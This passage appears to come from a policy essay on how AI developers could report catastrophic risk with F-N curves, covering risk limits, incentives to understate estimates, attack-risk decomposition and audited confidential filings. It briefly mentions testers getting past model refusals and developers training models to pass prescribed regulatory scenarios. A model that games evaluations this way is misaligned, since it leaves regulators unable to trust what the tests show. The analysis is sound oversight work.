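But somebody still has to decide where the threshold goes, and that depends on the same uncertain facts. In the worked example, the frequency of epidemics with at least 10 million deaths was

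F(10 million) = 0.01 × 0.1 × p × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00002 × p

Here p is the chance that an attacker who has the materials builds the virus with the model's help. The other factors are the attempts per year, the chance of getting the materials, the chance of avoiding arrest, the chance that the virus spreads, and the share of epidemics that are this severe. If a regulator allows such an event once in 10 million years, p must not exceed 0.5 percent. The developer can turn this limit into a capability threshold and test the model against it with volunteers who try harmless versions of the task.

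If the actual number of attempts is ten times higher, the threshold should be 0.05 percent. A developer that picks a threshold without this calculation still implicitly assumes some number of attempts, but nobody can check that assumption.

A wide range of estimates can also be enough for a decision. The British line allows events with a million or more deaths once in 100 million years. If a developer's range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million a year, even the low end is ten times the limit. If the range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 billion, the regulator can't tell whether the model passes, and should ask which uncertain step makes the range so wide.

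Unreliable estimates are a good reason not to approve a model just because its estimated risk is below a limit. They are a weaker reason to publish nothing, as long as the developer gives the range of estimates and explains where it comes from.

### The incentive to report low numbers

A company that needs a low risk estimate to release its model will be tempted to produce one. Small understatements would be enough. If an attack has five steps and the company halves its honest estimate of the probability of each, every value could look defensible, but the final frequency would be 32 times too low.

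Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate different steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much the model helps with acquiring the organism and another how much it helps with releasing it. Neither would know the final result, so it would be harder for them to aim for a particular one. Koessler and colleagues also suggest that regulators require companies to use outside assessors, or make the estimates themselves. Outside assessors help only if the company can't dismiss them for giving unwelcome answers. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

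A regulator can't wait for a pandemic to find out whether a developer's estimated frequency was too low, but it can test some of the probabilities that were multiplied to get the estimate. If a developer predicts that 5 percent of skilled testers will get past a model's refusals and 30 percent do, correcting that probability raises the estimated frequency sixfold. The regulator could also keep a record of such predictions and trust a developer's untested numbers less if its tested ones are usually too low.

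Fines may not deter developers much. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. It is also hard to prove that an estimate was dishonest when experts disagree by factors of a hundred.

The incentive to report low estimates would be weaker if regulators collected estimates for a few years before setting a limit. Companies would still want to look safe to customers and investors, but being allowed to sell a model would not depend on a low estimate during that time. Regulators would also learn how much honest estimates differ before choosing a limit.

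### Harms other than deaths

AI models can do serious harm without killing anyone. OpenAI's governance framework covers large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, but the company says it has only begun to work out how to assess this. Ziosi and colleagues write that risks to fundamental rights are hard to express in the usual terms of risk management. A developer judged by its F-N curve might neglect these harms because they don't appear on it.

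Financial damage should go on a second curve with dollars on the horizontal axis, as insurers use. Combining deaths and dollars into one curve would be a mistake because the existing definitions imply very different exchange rates between them. California treats 50 casualties as equivalent to $1 billion in damage, or $20 million per casualty. xAI's level implies $10 million per death. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, its older framework implies $100 million per person.

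Nobody has a good unit for a manipulated election or for AI systems that take control without killing anyone. Developers would have to describe such risks in words, and a regulator could still refuse to approve a model because of them. An F-N curve therefore can't be the whole report, but that isn't a reason to leave out deaths.

### Help for attackers

A detailed risk model could show terrorists which attacks a developer considers most likely to succeed, and the step at which attacks usually fail. Companies already publish some of this information. xAI lists five concrete steps in the design of a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues call this the leading practice in the industry. A table with the chance of success at each step would give an attacker more information than this list.

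The curve itself reveals much less, because it combines all the scenarios. An attacker who learns that events with a million deaths have a frequency of 1 in 5 million a year still wouldn't know how to cause one. A developer could therefore publish the curve and keep the scenarios confidential.

But then the public can't check the curve either. Somebody independent has to see the scenarios and say whether the numbers follow from them.

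### What should happen when a number is too high

People who want developers to estimate risk disagree about what the estimates are for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, thinks companies should disclose their estimates. If a company's own experts think there is a several percent chance that their work will kill everyone, people outside the company have an interest in knowing that, even if the experts are wrong.

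Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, including researchers from SaferAI, go further. They want developers to model their risks and regulators to compare the results with tolerances set beforehand.

Koessler and colleagues are more cautious. They recommend that developers use risk limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on those thresholds. Developers may also consider a limit directly when deciding about a particular model, but only as one factor among several. For example, exceeding the limit could oblige the company to inform its board or the regulator, or to have outsiders run more tests. Koessler and colleagues would give the limits more weight if risk estimates became more reliable.

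Caution about reported curves makes sense when the numbers are low, but less so when they are high. A company has an incentive to understate its risk, so a report that puts F(1 million) far above the limit is probably not an exaggeration. A regulator could reasonably stop a release based on such a report, unless the company finds a safeguard or shows that the benefits outweigh the risk. A report that puts the risk below the limit deserves less trust, and the regulator should still look at capability tests, security and the opinions of outside experts before allowing the release.

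This asymmetry would make honest companies worse off than dishonest ones, at least until the regulator has checked the estimates. That is another reason to begin with reports that have no automatic consequences.

### Simpler formats

A regulator that finds a full curve too demanding could ask for less:

| Format | Requires frequencies | Comparable with a limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three points with ranges | Yes | At those three points | Hides the curve between the points |
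| Tenfold bands | Roughly | If the limit is at the edge of a band | Hides most improvements |
| Confidential filing with audit | Yes | Yes | The public has to trust the auditor |
| Harm in prescribed scenarios | No | No | Leaves out how likely the harm is |

Reporting only F(50), F(1,000) and F(1 million) requires almost as much analysis as reporting a full curve, since the developer needs the scenarios either way. But experts can discuss three numbers and their ranges more easily than a family of curves. Because an F-N curve never rises, the three points bound the values between them, but the bounds can be very loose. In the worked example, F(1,000) is 0.002201 and F(1 million) is 0.0000002. The part of the curve between them could add anything from 0.2 to 2,200 expected deaths a year, while the true figure is 1.6. Developers should therefore report expected deaths along with the three points.

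A developer could instead report a frequency in tenfold bands, such as between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million a year. This avoids false precision and leaves less room for arguments over small differences. However, a safeguard that halves the frequency would move it into a lower band only about 30 percent of the time, so the report would usually not show the improvement. A company whose estimate was just above the edge of a band would also have a strong reason to lower it slightly. HSE had a similar worry about chemical companies that reported death tolls in ranges.

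Anthropic's policy shows how an audit of confidential filings could work. The company may remove sensitive details from a public Risk Report, but it must disclose that it has. It withheld an entire appendix from its first report under the new policy. In some cases, outside reviewers must receive an almost complete version and publish their opinion of the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days.

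Anthropic's policy requires this review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions prevent outsiders from judging the conclusions. Anthropic's oversight trust can ask for a review at other times. The company chooses the reviewers, but the trust must approve them. A mandatory scheme would be stronger if the regulator chose the reviewers and they reviewed every curve. The developer could then publish its three points while the regulator and the reviewers kept the scenarios confidential.

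Insurers in the United States face a similar problem with terrorism, because nobody can reliably predict how often terrorists will attack. They therefore often calculate what they would have to pay in a prescribed scenario, such as a truck bomb of a given size exploding at a given address. They can then see whether they have insured too many buildings on one street, even if they have no idea how likely the bomb is.

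An AI regulator could write such scenarios for developers. It might ask each developer how far five biology graduates with a year and $100,000 would get with the help of the developer's model, and how many people would die if they succeeded. Every developer would answer the same questions, so the answers would be easier to compare than curves built on different assumptions. The answers would also depend largely on things developers can test. But developers might train their models to refuse exactly the requests in the scenarios, so the regulator would have to change the details regularly and keep some secret.

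Insurers can do without frequencies because they mainly need to know whether they could pay for a disaster, but a regulator that wants to prevent disasters also needs to know how likely they are. The regulator could estimate how often people attempt each scenario and combine that with the developers' answers to calculate a rough F-N curve. Developers would then not have to estimate the number of terrorists, and the regulator could update every company's curve at once when the intelligence changed.
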